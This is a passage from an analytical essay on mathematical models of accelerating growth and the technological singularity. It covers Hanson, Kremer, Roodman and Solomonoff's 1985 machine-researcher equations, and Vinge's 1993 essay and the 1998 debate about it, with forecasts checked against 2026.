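A combination of exponentials, like a hyperbola, can describe a history of accelerating growth. In 2000 the economist Robin Hanson fitted two million years of world output with three exponentials, one for each era. Output doubled about every 224,000 years under hunting, every 909 years under farming and every 6.3 years under industry. This combination fitted the data better than a hyperbola did, partly because three exponentials have at least six adjustable numbers and a hyperbola has three.

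Within each of Hanson's eras, growth is exponential and has no infinity point. The growth rate rises only when one era changes to the next, by factors of about 246 and then 144. Another change of this size would make output double every 9 to 16 days. Roodman points out that an endless series of such changes would still lead to a singularity, meaning infinite output at a finite date. If every era lasted for a similar number of doublings, each would be far shorter than the last, so their lengths would add up to a finite total.

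Hanson's figure for industry has not matched recent growth well. His doubling time of 6.3 years implies that the world economy should have been accelerating toward growth of more than 11% a year. According to Roodman, the economy took 19 years to double, from 2000 to 2019.

In 2001 the physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette fitted population and output with curves that reach infinity at the same finite time, around 2052. They knew that population growth had already peaked, and treated the slowdown as a sign that the transition to a new regime was beginning. This makes their claim hard to test, because continued acceleration and its end would both count as support.

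Whether one curve or several eras fits better depends on growth during the farming era. Under a hyperbola, the growth rate should have risen steadily with population, while under Hanson's account it should have stayed about the same for thousands of years. Kremer's own figures fit Hanson's account better. Population grew by 0.069% a year in the thousand years after 4000 BC, when there were 7 million people, and by 0.056% a year in the two centuries after AD 1, when there were 170 million. Under a strict hyperbola, the second rate would be 24 times the first. From 4000 BC to AD 1000, growth averaged about 0.073% a year, a doubling roughly every 950 years, which is close to Hanson's 909.

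This would be strong evidence if the figures were reliable, but the researcher Ben Garfinkel objects that the ancient data are too weak to support conclusions about how growth changed over time. Kremer's population figures before 200 BC rest on archaeology and anthropology because no censuses are available. He gives 4 million people for 10,000 BC and 5 million for 5000 BC, and the error in these figures could easily be larger than the 1 million difference between them.

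The data sets also share much of their material. Kremer took the figures from 10,000 BC to 1900 from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. DeLong (1998), who estimated world output back to one million BC, took the population figures from Kremer. The economic historian Angus Maddison's estimates are the main alternative, but What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) notes that they also draw heavily on McEvedy and Jones for the period before 1500. Agreement between studies that use these series therefore adds little evidence. The problem is worse for output because Maddison's figures for income per person, which DeLong used, began only in 1820, so earlier incomes had to be inferred.

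Kremer anticipated part of this objection, arguing that random errors should hide the pattern instead of creating it. If historians underestimate the population in some year, growth after that year will look too fast, so small populations will appear to grow quickly, the reverse of what the model predicts. Also, McEvedy and Jones thought of history as a series of jumps after major inventions, so their assumptions would not have pushed the figures toward a hyperbola.

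These replies help answer the claim that acceleration is an illusion. Growth was clearly faster in the twentieth century than in the Middle Ages, and faster in the Middle Ages than in the Stone Age. Garfinkel's objection is much stronger against claims to know the shape of the acceleration, and the infinity point depends entirely on that shape.

### Roodman's model of world output

Roodman's 2020 paper improved the statistics by building random shocks into the growth process itself. This allows for lasting effects, as when an epidemic delays an invention and so changes all later growth. Earlier studies usually drew one smooth curve through the data and measured each point's distance from it, which treats every departure as a temporary error.

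In the simplest version of the model, the growth rate of world output y at each moment has three parts:

growth rate = s × y^B + δ + random shock

The first part makes growth depend on the size of the economy, and B measures how strongly. The constant δ (delta) covers steady influences such as depreciation, the wearing out of buildings and machines. Growth is exponential apart from the shocks if B is zero, but the economy tends toward infinity in finite time if B is above zero.

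Using estimates of world output back to 10,000 BC, Roodman found B = 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, so each doubling of output multiplies the first part of the growth rate by about 1.46. Most observations fell between the 40th and 60th percentiles of what the model predicted from the data before them. Starting from output in 2019, the model gave a median date of 2047 for infinite output and a probability of about one in 10^69 that output would never become infinite.

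That last number depends on the equation being right. It includes the chance of bad luck within the model, but not the chance that the model no longer describes the world. Roodman does not take the infinity literally and notes that it conflicts with the laws of physics.

It also conflicts with recent growth. Without the random shocks and the constant, an economy with B = 0.55 that will reach infinity in 28 years must already be growing by about 6.5% a year. World output grew by about 3.7% a year between 2000 and 2019. From that starting rate, the same calculation gives infinity in about 50 years, around 2069.

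Roodman answers that steady modern growth is harder to explain than accelerating growth. Standard economic models produce constant growth only if the modeller assumes it, for instance by fixing the rate of technological progress from outside the model. Once every input can grow in response to output, growth almost always speeds up or collapses. Population growth might have kept economic growth steady, but in the United States it fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, while output per person kept growing at about 1.7%. Roodman therefore finds it hard to rule out that the last century or two were a temporary departure from the long-run pattern, though they may equally be the beginning of a permanent slowdown.

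A reply to *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, Roodman's summary of the work, argues that there is less of a puzzle because models of early growth naturally stop working at some point. This one stopped working when higher incomes no longer led people to have more children. Kremer had adjusted the model to allow for this, and the reply recommends doing the same.

The reply is persuasive because Roodman's equation contains only output. It does not distinguish a world that spends its gains on more people from one that spends them on larger houses, although only the first adds inventors. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021) gives a similar explanation for both the long acceleration and the steady growth of the last 150 years. Growth sped up while richer societies had more children and stopped speeding up when they began to have fewer.

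Roodman also considers what happens if economic activity can use up natural resources. The infinities then disappear, but an explosion can turn into a collapse. Roodman concludes more broadly that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of fairly regular growth suggest. This conclusion follows from the feedback in the models and would matter even if the date of 2047 were badly wrong.

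### From output back to researchers

A model can reach an infinity point without AI or any rise in intelligence. The loop between people and ideas, which may have operated for most of history, is enough to produce one. The infinity was useless as a forecast of population size, because the actual population grew to only 2.8 times its 1960 level.

The writer Scott Alexander argued in a 2019 essay that the singularity, here the infinite value toward which economic growth seemed to be heading, was "cancelled" around 1960. The time the world economy took to double had been shrinking for thousands of years, and then it stopped. Alexander's explanation is close to Kremer's. Richer societies once produced more people, and so more inventors, but modern ones put much of their extra output into machines such as tractors, which can replace farm workers but cannot invent anything. Sending more people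 to university made up for some of the loss, but the share of people who do research cannot keep rising forever.

Alexander also wrote that Kurzweil took the infinity at the end of this trend very seriously and expected the economy to reach it. Kurzweil himself has said that growth rates remain finite, which contradicts Alexander's account.

Artificial intelligence could restore the missing link between output and the number of researchers. If computers can do research, a society can add researchers by buying more computers. The new researchers improve technology, which raises output and pays for more computers. The machines need to be only about as good at research as people, not ultraintelligent in Good's sense. Using them would also remove the biological limit that ended the earlier loop, because copying a program takes far less than the nine months of a pregnancy. Building the computers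 to run the copies takes longer than copying the program.

Kremer's numbers give a rough idea of the effect. With a fixed number of researchers, φ = 0.4 means that dA/dt is proportional to A^0.4, and the percentage growth rate falls as technology improves. Now suppose the number of researchers is proportional to technology, because each doubling of technology makes it possible to fund twice as many AI researchers. With ψ = 1.2, this raises the exponent by 1.2 to 1.6, and there is an infinity point again.

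The infinity point need not be close. If technology starts out growing by 2% a year, this equation reaches infinity after about 83 years. For the date to be much earlier, AI would have to make growth much faster at the start, for example by adding a very large number of researchers at once. The result also depends on φ and ψ. Kremer estimated these for whole economies over long periods, and they may be quite different for research on AI itself.

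The new loop would also depend on human decisions, at least at first. Someone would have to choose to spend the extra output on research computers instead of consumption, just as the old loop depended on families choosing to have more children when they could afford them.

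## Solomonoff's infinity point, 1985

In 1985, Solomonoff wrote equations for the feedback loop between computers and research. In his model, a community of computer scientists makes computing cheaper, so a fixed budget buys more and more machines that do computer science themselves.

Hall (2013), in *Further Reflections on the Timescale of AI*, calls Solomonoff's 1985 work "arguably the first formal mathematical model" of the technological singularity, using "singularity" loosely to mean runaway progress. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in Google DeepMind's report *From AGI to ASI*, credit Solomonoff with the first discussion of hyperbolic growth in AI self-improvement. Von Foerster's doomsday curve was 25 years older, but it described human population growth rather than AI.

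### Seven milestones

Solomonoff divided the history and future of AI into seven milestones.

| Milestone | What it is | When Solomonoff expected it |
|---|---|---|
| A | Modern AI research begins at a summer workshop at Dartmouth College | 1956 |
| B | A general theory of problem solving | Probably 2 to 25 years after 1985, possibly 1 to 50 |
| C | A machine that can usefully work on improving itself | As little as 5 or 10 years after B |
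| D | A machine that can read almost any English text and store the contents in a useful form | As little as 5 or 10 years after B |
| E | A machine near human level at solving problems in its fields | A few years after C and D |
| F | A machine with about the capacity of the whole computer science community | Not much more than 10 years after E |
| G | A machine with many times that capacity | About 11 years after the equations below begin to apply |

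A machine can reach milestone E without being able to do everything a person can. Solomonoff expected it to work in mathematics, science and industry, and wanted computer science to be an early field because progress there makes the next machines cheaper. Going from E to F takes no new idea, because although the first machine is expensive to train, its memory can be copied quickly into others. Solomonoff estimated that computer science depends on several thousand creative people at most, so ten thousand copies of the E machine would roughly match them.

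Solomonoff thought B was the bottleneck because the commercial success of expert systems, programs built from the rules and facts of one specialty, was drawing students away from general theory, which was his own subject. In her memoir *Ray Solomonoff and The New Probability* (2026), his widow, Grace Solomonoff, describes him at 16 as already captivated by the idea of a general technique for solving all problems. Özkural's *Diverse Consequences of Algorithmic Probability* identifies B with Solomonoff's theory of prediction, which gives more weight to shorter programs, and with a search method by the mathematician Leonid Levin. But the theory and the search method were both published more than ten years before the 1985 paper, which still lists B as a future event. Solomonoff evidently wanted something more practical, since his description of B includes ways to run the theory on real computers.

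### The equations

Let c be the effective size of the computer science community, counting both people and machines, and let x be the computing power that a dollar buys. Both equal 1 at the start. Let R be the rate of spending on machine researchers. If R = 1, a year's spending at the starting prices buys machines equal in effective size to the whole human community.

The community grows as fast as the budget can buy machines:

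dc/dt = Rx

Computing improves at a percentage rate proportional to the size of the community:

d(ln x)/dt = Ac

Solomonoff assumed that the human community alone halves the cost of computing every four years. With c = 1, ln x therefore rises by ln 2, or 0.693, in four years, which gives A = 0.693/4 = 0.1733. Once machines have doubled the size of the community, the cost halves every two years.

To combine the equations, write the second as dx/dt = Acx and divide the first by it. The x cancels, leaving dc/dx = R/(Ac), or Ac dc = R dx. Adding up both sides from the starting values gives A(c² − 1)/2 = R(x − 1). Putting this expression for Rx into the first equation gives

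dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

Once c is large, the c² term outweighs the rest and growth is hyperbolic. The community reaches infinite size in finite time for any R above zero, but its size stays at 1 if R is zero.

Solomonoff gave the times to infinity for three values of R. The equation also has an exact solution. For R above A/2, the time is 2 arctan(k)/(Ak), where k² = 2R/A − 1. For smaller values, a similar formula uses a logarithm.

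| R | Printed time | Exact time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.62 years | 4.5 years |
| 0.1 | 11.11 years | 11.0 years |
| 0.01 | 21.51 years | 21.4 years |

The printed times are all slightly too long, perhaps because Solomonoff calculated them numerically in small steps, but the error does not affect the argument. Cutting the budget by a factor of 100 makes the wait less than five times as long, so the infinity depends much less on spending than on the assumption that researchers can keep making computing cheaper at the same rate.

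The feedback in these equations runs only through hardware prices and spending. Milestone C is a machine that works on its own improvement, but the equations have no term for that improvement, so a machine researcher bought in year ten is no smarter than one bought in year one. Solomonoff's argument depends only on copies getting cheaper, while Good's depends on each machine designing a better one. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, describes recent models built on the efficiency of AI as showing a "labour explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion, and that description also fits Solomonoff's model.

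Ord also gives a simplified version of Solomonoff's model. In it, digital researchers do all the work and think twice as fast whenever computing speed doubles, so each doubling takes half as long as the last. This version leaves out the budget and the human scientists. In the original equations, the machines increase in number rather than speed, and at first they are a small addition to a human community.

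### The forecast behind the infinity

Solomonoff identified where the equations would break down. Computing costs had fallen exponentially only because of a series of radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits. He foresaw enough new technologies to reduce costs by several more factors of ten. Beyond those, he wrote, "we only have a faith based on performance of the past".

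Solomonoff conceded that "infinity is a bit high", but he thought it very likely that the community would grow by a factor of at least 100 in the 11 years, which would be milestone G. To date the infinity point, he guessed that hardware with the power of a human brain cost $10 million in 1985, so ten thousand such machines would cost $100 billion. If the price halved every four years, they would cost about $100 million after forty years. Spending $10 million a year from then on corresponds to R = 0.1. The 11 years therefore start in 2025, and the infinity point falls in about 2036, provided that milestone E has arrived by the start.

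When R = 0.1, most of the growth comes late. The community takes 5.3 years to double and 9.8 years to grow tenfold. It reaches 100 times its original size after 10.9 years, only six weeks before the infinity. By then a dollar must buy about 8,700 times as much computing as at the start, and this figure must be doubling every two weeks. It is hard to believe that the chip industry could replace its products that often, so the equations probably fail before the community grows hundredfold.

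Solomonoff thought a community 100 times larger would produce a century of science every year. He asked readers to imagine relativity, quantum mechanics, aircraft, nuclear weapons and computers, all products of the previous hundred years, arriving in a single year. He suggested having the machines explain each new technology, and thought people would be foolish to use one that nobody could understand. His worry went back to his student days, when, Grace Solomonoff recalls, he called for a conference of scientists on the possibilities and dangers of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and animals, and got no response.

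At the end of the paper, Solomonoff wrote that his price for hardware equivalent to a brain might be too low by a factor of 3 to 10, but that he had probably overestimated the hardware needed to match the whole community by at least as much. Like Good, he expected the parts of one large machine to communicate far better than separate scientists can, so a machine with n times the capacity should produce much more than n times the science.

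In the models that Ord reviews, economists usually assume that doubling the number of researchers less than doubles their output, because researchers duplicate work and are hard to coordinate. Özkural similarly argued that human scientists who do not share what they know waste time on the same dead ends, and proposed shorter patents and free software licences as the world approached the infinity point. Solomonoff's equations make output exactly proportional to the size of the community, which falls between the economists' assumption and the opposite view that doubling the community more than doubles its output.

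### If computing gets harder to improve

The model's most doubtful assumption is that A is constant, which means that a given number of researchers can double computing per dollar in four years however far computing has advanced. Ord points out that Moore's law, the long exponential improvement in computer chips, has needed increasing labour and capital to continue. If a growing workforce produces only a steady rate of improvement, each researcher must be contributing less.

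A small change to the second equation allows for this. Solomonoff did not make it, and the results below are a new calculation. Let

d(ln x)/dt = Ac/x^β

where β (beta) measures how quickly the work gets harder. At β = 0 this is the original model. At β = 1 each doubling of computing per dollar takes twice as much research as the one before, and in general it takes 2^β times as much.

The same steps as before give A(c² − 1)/2 = R(x^(1+β) − 1)/(1 + β). When x is large, c is proportional to x^((1+β)/2), and substituting this into the second equation makes dx/dt proportional to x^((3−β)/2). x reaches infinity in finite time if this exponent is above 1, which happens when β is below 1. At β = 1 the exponent is 1 and growth is eventually exponential. When β is above 1, growth is eventually slower than exponential, and at β = 2, for example, computing per dollar eventually grows only as the square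 of time.

With R = 0.1, the results are as follows.

| β | Research for each doubling, compared with the last | Community reaches 100 | Community reaches infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | the same | 10.9 years | 11.0 years |
| 0.5 | 1.41 times | 20 years | 26 years |
| 0.75 | 1.68 times | 27 years | 56 years |
| 1 | 2 times | 36 years | never |
| 2 | 4 times | 81 years | never |

As β rises from 0 to 1, the infinity point moves from 11 years to 56 and then disappears. The hundredfold community is less sensitive to β, and arrives only nine years later at β = 1 than at β = 0.75. Whether the model has an infinity point is therefore a poor guide to when machine researchers will transform science.

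Adding machine researchers does not guarantee faster progress. At β = 1 and R = 0.1, computing per dollar at first doubles every four years, but the doubling time lengthens toward 5.3 years because the work gets harder faster than the budget can add researchers. The long-run growth rate is the square root of AR, so a larger budget would shorten the doubling time instead, to 1.7 years at R = 1.

If computing improves at a steady exponential rate, β can be estimated from history as the growth rate of the research effort divided by the growth rate of computing per dollar. For example, if computing per dollar doubles every four years and the number of researchers doubles every eight, β is 0.5. Its inverse, 1/β, corresponds to r, the returns to research in later work on software, so the threshold β = 1 is the same as r = 1.

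The equations also have no delays, so research done today lowers prices today. A minimum time for each step would rule out an infinity, as it would for Good's successive machines. Ord thinks it very unlikely that these times can shrink toward zero. His example of a step that takes decades is designing a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the finest chips.

Even a short delay between research and lower prices slows growth considerably. Suppose β is zero and R is 0.1, but research takes two years to lower prices. Solving the delayed equations step by step gives a community about seven times its original size after 11 years, when the original model gives an infinite one. The community still passes 100 times its original size soon after year 14.

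### The forecasts in 2026

Solomonoff underestimated how fast hardware would improve. He assumed that the cost of computing would halve every four years, which means about 19% more computing per dollar each year. Genewein and colleagues put the average over six decades at about 50%. At that rate, computing becomes about 11 million times cheaper in forty years, rather than a thousand times. This exceeds the 8.7-million-fold improvement he needed for milestone G (a factor of 1,000 by 2025, then a further factor of about 8,700), so his faith in technologies not yet discovered was reasonable. The dollar cost of a brain's worth of computing is harder to assess, because nobody has settled how much computing a brain does.

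The faster trend also brings the infinity closer in the original model. At 50% a year instead of 19%, with R still at 0.1, the infinity arrives about six years after the start rather than 11.

In 2011, Özkural used energy efficiency to estimate when the infinity point could begin. *Diverse Consequences of Algorithmic Probability* puts the brain at about 5 trillion calculations per second per watt and Nvidia's Fermi chips at about 6 billion, which makes the brain roughly 800 times as efficient. If chip efficiency rose by 85% a year, as Nvidia projected, chips would match the brain by 2023. At the historical rate of about 60% a year, they would match it in 2026. People could then run simulated brains faster than real ones and with less energy, even if every other approach to AI had failed.

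Özkural called this a weak condition but acknowledged that it required a working simulation of a whole brain. Efficient chips do not provide that simulation, and electricity is only part of the cost of a computer. The argument also covers only the starting point of Solomonoff's equations and gives no reason to think that the simulated researchers would keep making computing cheaper. The AI systems that contribute to research in 2026 are trained neural networks rather than simulated brains.

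Machines have largely reached milestone D. In 2011 Özkural still listed it as unrealised, but leading models now read and discuss almost any English text. They fall short in one respect, because a trained model usually does not retain what it reads unless someone stores the text for it. Solomonoff also picked the right method, which was learning. He considered it essential because the meaning of words varies so much with context that programming every nuance by hand would be too arduous. If B took the 2 to 25 years he thought likely, D would come between roughly 1992 and 2020, so machines reached it at or just after the end of his range.

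AI has reached Milestone E in mathematics and much of programming. Genewein and colleagues list a proof that the equations of fluid flow can reach infinite values in finite time when an outside force drives the fluid. They also list the translation of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, and AI-designed improvements to circuits in production chips. The chip improvements are a small instance of the feedback in Solomonoff's model.

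By Solomonoff's reasoning, milestone F should follow almost at once, because AI companies already run far more than ten thousand copies of their models. If each copy could replace a computer scientist, c would be well above 2 and computing costs would be falling at more than twice their usual rate. Genewein and colleagues instead describe a steady trend in hardware, and write that the automation of AI research has only just begun. One explanation is that chips take years to design and manufacture. Another is that the copies can't yet fully replace scientists. Ord notes that a system could complete routine computer tasks with perfect reliability and still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning. Solomonoff's model doesn't account for such a system, because it treats all computing power as equivalent to researchers who can do the whole job.

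## Vinge on superhuman intelligence, 1993

Vinge's 1993 essay is about minds cleverer than people, whereas the machine researchers in Solomonoff's model are no cleverer than the people they join. The essay has no equations, and it combines two claims that the word "singularity" tends to obscure. The first is Good's feedback, in which better minds design still better ones. The second is that people could not predict what such minds would do.

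### From a rejected story to an empty Earth

Vinge first encountered the limit on prediction as a fiction writer. According to *Vinge's Road to the Singularity* (2012), the science fiction editor John W. Campbell rejected an early Vinge story about a superintelligent human with the note "You can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." An author cannot portray a mind much better than their own. Vinge had more success with "Bookworm, Run!" (1966), whose hero is a chimpanzee with roughly human intelligence.

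Vinge first spoke of a technological singularity at an AI conference in 1982 and first wrote about it in his January 1983 *Omni* column. In the column, quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, he compared the change to "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". He also complained that writers could no longer tell realistic stories about an interstellar future, and that a story set more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between to hold progress back. In a 2001 interview, Vinge explained that once machines matched human intelligence, the creative impetus would no longer come from people. That reason would apply at any speed of progress.

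The 1986 novel *Marooned in Realtime* adds acceleration. Its characters emerge after 2250 from "bobbles", sealed spheres in which time stops, to find the cities in ruins and everyone gone. Stewart Brand, in *The Singularity* (1999), describes how they reconstruct the last years before the disappearance and find that innovations that had once taken years were taking months and then days, until the record stops. The characters call this the Singularity, a point at which "extrapolation breaks down" and only models beyond their own intelligence would work.

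In Vinge's novel, innovation times shrink from years to days. This could produce an infinity point, but the survivors find a gap in the evidence rather than an infinite quantity. *Vinge's Road to the Singularity* notes that Vinge never confirms the explanation the novel seems to favour, that people became ultraintelligent and left. In one episode a group learns to distil antimatter from the sun, and two years later a slightly more intelligent group finds the project boring. The second group is hard to predict because its interests have changed, and a graph of technological power would not show that change.

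### The argument of the 1993 essay

Vinge presented the essay at a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993. It lists four ways in which technology might produce greater-than-human intelligence:

- Engineers might build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- Large computer networks, together with their users, might "wake up" as a superhuman entity.
- The links between people and computers might become so close that the users count as superhumanly intelligent.
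- Biologists might improve the human brain.

Vinge saw the variety of routes as a reason for confidence. The first three all rely on better computer hardware, and he added in a later note that the fourth does too, indirectly, so the routes are less independent than they seem. He called the routes that build on human minds "intelligence amplification" and thought them much easier than pure AI, because they start with intelligence that already works.

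Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, basing his forecast largely on the steady improvement of hardware. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been saying this for thirty years, so Vinge gave specific dates, writing that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

Nobody knew how much computing a brain does. At a 1992 workshop that Vinge describes, most participants thought computers would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years, between 2002 and 2032. A minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than people assumed, and that the hardware might be ten orders of magnitude short. If computing power doubled every eighteen months, even that gap would close in about fifty years. Vinge nevertheless thought the singularity might never come in this case, because better hardware requires ever more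 complicated design work. If people could not automate that work, hardware progress would begin to level off in the early 2000s.

Vinge used an analogy with evolution to argue that progress would speed up once superhuman intelligence existed. Natural selection tests each solution in the real world, which takes many lives and generations. People can imagine the results of an action before taking it, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that run such simulations faster still would bring a change as large as the one from animals to people. Vinge saw no reason why this faster progress should not include making still more intelligent entities, "on a still-shorter time scale". He then quoted Good's argument and said that Good had captured "the essence of the runaway".

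The analogy supports a large speed-up, at least for problems that can be solved by thinking. It does not show how long each later step would take, so the essay leaves open whether the steps would lead to an infinity point.

The argument that old models would fail depends on a distinction between "weakly superhuman" minds, which are human-like but run faster, and "strongly superhuman" minds, which are better in some way that speed cannot provide. Vinge asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years of dog life, would ever reach a human insight. He thought the best guesses about the world after the singularity would come from considering strong superhumanity, but that most speculation considered only the weak kind.

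This means the limit on prediction and the feedback can occur separately. Suppose engineers build one strongly superhuman mind that never designs another, and world output grows by 3% a year both before and after. There is no intelligence explosion, but people may be unable to foresee anything the mind invents. In Solomonoff's equations, by contrast, researchers of ordinary human ability produce an infinity point. People might fail to keep up with so many researchers, but they could understand each one.

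### Whether anything becomes infinite

Vinge never claims that progress becomes infinite. His strongest phrase is "an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control", and exponential growth is finite at every date, though he probably did not mean "exponential" as a precise growth law. Where he quantifies the change, it is also finite. Developments that people had expected in "a million years", if ever, would likely come within the next century, about ten thousand times faster.

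The term "singularity" suggests infinity, a meaning Vinge rejected three times in one set of replies in 1998. He agreed with the physicist and novelist Gregory Benford that his version did not imply that anything becomes infinite, and repeated this to the writer Damien Broderick. Peter McCluskey wanted to rename the idea because the word's mathematical connotations misled people. Vinge agreed that the suggestion of something "going infinite" was probably the term's greatest weakness, and he liked McCluskey's alternative, "the transcendence", though it had religious associations.

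In the 2002 *Singularity Chat with Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil*, it was Kurzweil who mentioned infinity. He said von Neumann had expected technology to reach "almost infinite power", but that idea does not appear in Ulam's sentence about his conversation with von Neumann. Vinge passed on a remark by the roboticist Hans Moravec that someone whose intellect was rising along the curve would see no singularity, and that only an observer who stayed at the human level would find the transition unknowable.

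Vinge is slightly more cautious in two 2005 talks. His slides for both *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005* and *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005* describe the singularity as "not necessarily a place where anything becomes infinite", which leaves open the possibility that something does. The September slides add that a mathematical singularity is a place where "some regularity property is lost". For example, the absolute value of x is zero at x = 0, but its slope jumps there from −1 to 1, so the rule that held on one side fails on the other.

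The reading list for the September talk includes Johansen and Sornette's paper on population and output curves that reach infinity around 2052. Vinge noted that the paper arrives at strangeness in the near future "from a very different direction". So he knew of the infinity point as a property of growth curves and considered it a separate line of thought from his own.

### The 1998 discussion

Hanson thought that conversations about the singularity wandered too much for anyone to examine the idea. For *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (1998), he invited 34 people, including Good, to comment. Thirteen did, not including Good. Vinge replied to each of them, and an open debate followed on an email list from September 6 to 20.

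Five years after the 1993 essay, Vinge began by reducing the idea to two points. Superhuman intelligence was a plausible outcome if technical progress continued for another few years, and its existence would yield forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". Neither point covers the speed of progress after the event, and this core claim leaves out Good's feedback, which takes up much of the 1993 essay.

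Vinge still expected a very fast transition, and this drew the most effective criticism. Hanson wrote on September 7 that many people would accept that superhuman minds might transform the world over a billion years, but Vinge thought it likely within a few years of their arrival. When asked for a reason, Vinge had repeated the analogy with evolution. Hanson read the analogy as a claim that progress speeds up when the processors doing the thinking get faster. He objected that progress had accelerated greatly over a hundred thousand years while human brains ran at the same speed, and that computers had become enormously faster during the twentieth century without much effect on the rate of progress.

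Kremer's model of people and ideas accounts for the first problem, since progress could speed up as the number of people rose, without anyone thinking faster. Vinge had not denied this. The second problem is less damaging than it looks, because twentieth-century computers did calculations for researchers but could not replace them. Speeding up one part of the work does little if people still do the rest at their old pace. But this defence also weakens Vinge's case for a transition lasting days, since experiments and construction would slow a superhuman researcher in the same way.

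The philosopher Max More found human-level AI plausible but doubted that superintelligence would follow quickly, or that it would then change everything within weeks, because it would have to work with slower people and institutions. Vinge answered that most people found human-level AI the harder part to believe. On speed, he pointed to the evolutionary analogy, but added that a slow transition would be much safer and that he hoped for one.

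Benford argued that a "resistive term" can remove any singularity, as friction or electrical resistance does in physics. He gave no equation, but the hyperbolic law dW/dt = 0.1W², which takes W from 1 to infinity in ten years, can illustrate the effect. Subtracting a resistance of 0.001W³, which is negligible at first but grows faster than the 0.1W² term, makes W level off at 100. W still reaches 50 after about 10.3 years and 99 after about 10.8. This resistance removes the infinity point but leaves nearly all of the upheaval, so the objection does little to weaken Vinge's claim, which never involved infinity. Vinge wondered what form the resistance would take, since some apparent barriers might be misconceptions. He disagreed with Benford's suggestion that the superhumans would still depend on everyone else for physical power, because they could soon build their own infrastructure.

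More of the commentators objected to the claim that superhuman minds would be unknowable. Vinge had compared people's understanding of such minds to a goldfish's understanding of people. Hanson replied that a goldfish fails because it cannot think abstractly at all, and that any mind that can think abstractly could understand higher minds at least in a general way, though perhaps slowly. Vinge admitted he had no "killer argument" against this. He still felt intuitively that Hanson was wrong, but over the previous five or ten years he had found increasingly plausible the more level-headed view that a superhuman might have a conscious self no deeper than a person's, supported by extraordinarily good intuition.

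The physicist Michael Nielsen pointed out that physical law and mathematics make some achievements impossible for any mind, however intelligent. Vinge accepted that there are clear goals no superhuman could reach. People can use these limits to know something about the world after the singularity, just as a weak chess player who cannot foresee a champion's moves can still be sure that they will be legal and that the champion will win.

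By September 7, Hanson was mostly satisfied that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable". Vinge had considerably weakened his claim since the 1995 *Wired* interview, in which he called things beyond the singularity "completely unknowable". In the 2005 slides, what follows is only "intrinsically less knowable" than what came before. This weaker claim is easier to defend, but it is a matter of degree, and people in 1800 could have said the same about the twentieth century.

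On September 19 Vinge explained why he preferred "singularity" to "horizon", a word some participants had proposed because a horizon recedes as one approaches it. Flexible human minds could adjust to past horizons, he argued, but this change would be more like the difference between a chimpanzee and a human. He agreed that "horizon" would be the better word for what a person who became superhuman would see, but doubted that it would be the same person, just as it would be odd to say that an early embryo had merely moved on to better things when it became a child, even though the child contains everything the embryo was.

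### Hard and soft takeoff

Vinge's later writing treats the speed of the transition as an open question. In notes from 2003, printed with the essay in *Technological Singularity* (2013), he distinguished a "hard takeoff", in which the passage to superhuman control takes a few hundred hours, from a "soft takeoff", which takes decades or perhaps more than a century. In the September 2005 slides, a hard takeoff takes perhaps less than 100 hours and a soft takeoff takes years. Neither pair of definitions covers a transition of several months.

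Vinge thought planning was possible only in a soft takeoff. A hard takeoff would resemble an avalanche or an earthquake, and its most nightmarish form would be an arms race between two states, with the equivalent of decades of espionage packed into the final hours. In the September talk he named Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* as an example of a soft takeoff. He counted both kinds as singularities, so his definition cannot require an explosion in the sense of a sudden event.

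Vinge also allowed that there might be no singularity. He thought the strongest argument against it was one he had missed in the 1993 essay, that people might build hardware as powerful as a brain but never learn to organise it. He expressed this as a half-joking "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", which states that the maximum effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of hardware power. Each doubling of computing power then adds the same fixed amount to that maximum, so if hardware improves exponentially, software improves only linearly. In 2007 he gave a talk on futures without a singularity. According to the Long Now Foundation (2007), the one he thought most probable was a "Wheel of Time", in which catastrophes and recoveries follow one another.

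### The forecast in December 2026

In 2003 Vinge still considered 2005 to 2030 a reasonable range for the arrival of superhuman intelligence. Four years of that range remain. His central expectation was thirty years from March 1993, but by March 2023 no machine had surpassed people overall.

AI systems now surpass people at some research tasks, but not at research as a whole, so they fall short of Good's ultraintelligent machine. Whether they fall short of Vinge's "greater than human intelligence" is less clear, because he never defined the phrase and would have counted a close enough partnership of person and computer. Even in 1993 he thought that someone with a PhD and a good workstation could get top marks on any written intelligence test. The consequence he predicted is a better way to judge whether superhuman intelligence has arrived. He wrote in the essay's abstract that shortly after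 the means to create it arrive, "the human era will be ended", but people still run the world's governments, companies and laboratories.

Vinge also proposed signs to watch for, and one of them has held up very well. He wrote in 1998 that if programmers went on designing large systems by deterministic engineering, he would bet on Murphy's Counterpoint. If they turned to unpredictable methods borrowed from biology, the singularity was probably coming, and within ten or fifteen years the most powerful systems might best be described in animal terms. The leading AI systems of 2026 are neural networks, which engineers train without being able to fully specify their behaviour in advance. In his account of a world without a singularity, hardware progress would have stalled in the early 2000s, but it did not. Another of his signs, lasting technological unemployment, has not clearly appeared. He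 also seems to have been wrong that amplifying human intelligence would be much easier than building pure AI, since AI has advanced much further than direct links between brains and computers.

So far the transition looks more like Vinge's soft takeoff, in which people may disagree even about the starting date, as they did when Altman declared in July that the singularity had begun. But the gradual progress of recent years doesn't rule out a hard takeoff before the end of 2030, because Vinge defined a hard takeoff as a transition "without obvious precursors".

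## The equations of Moravec and Kurzweil, 1999 to 2005

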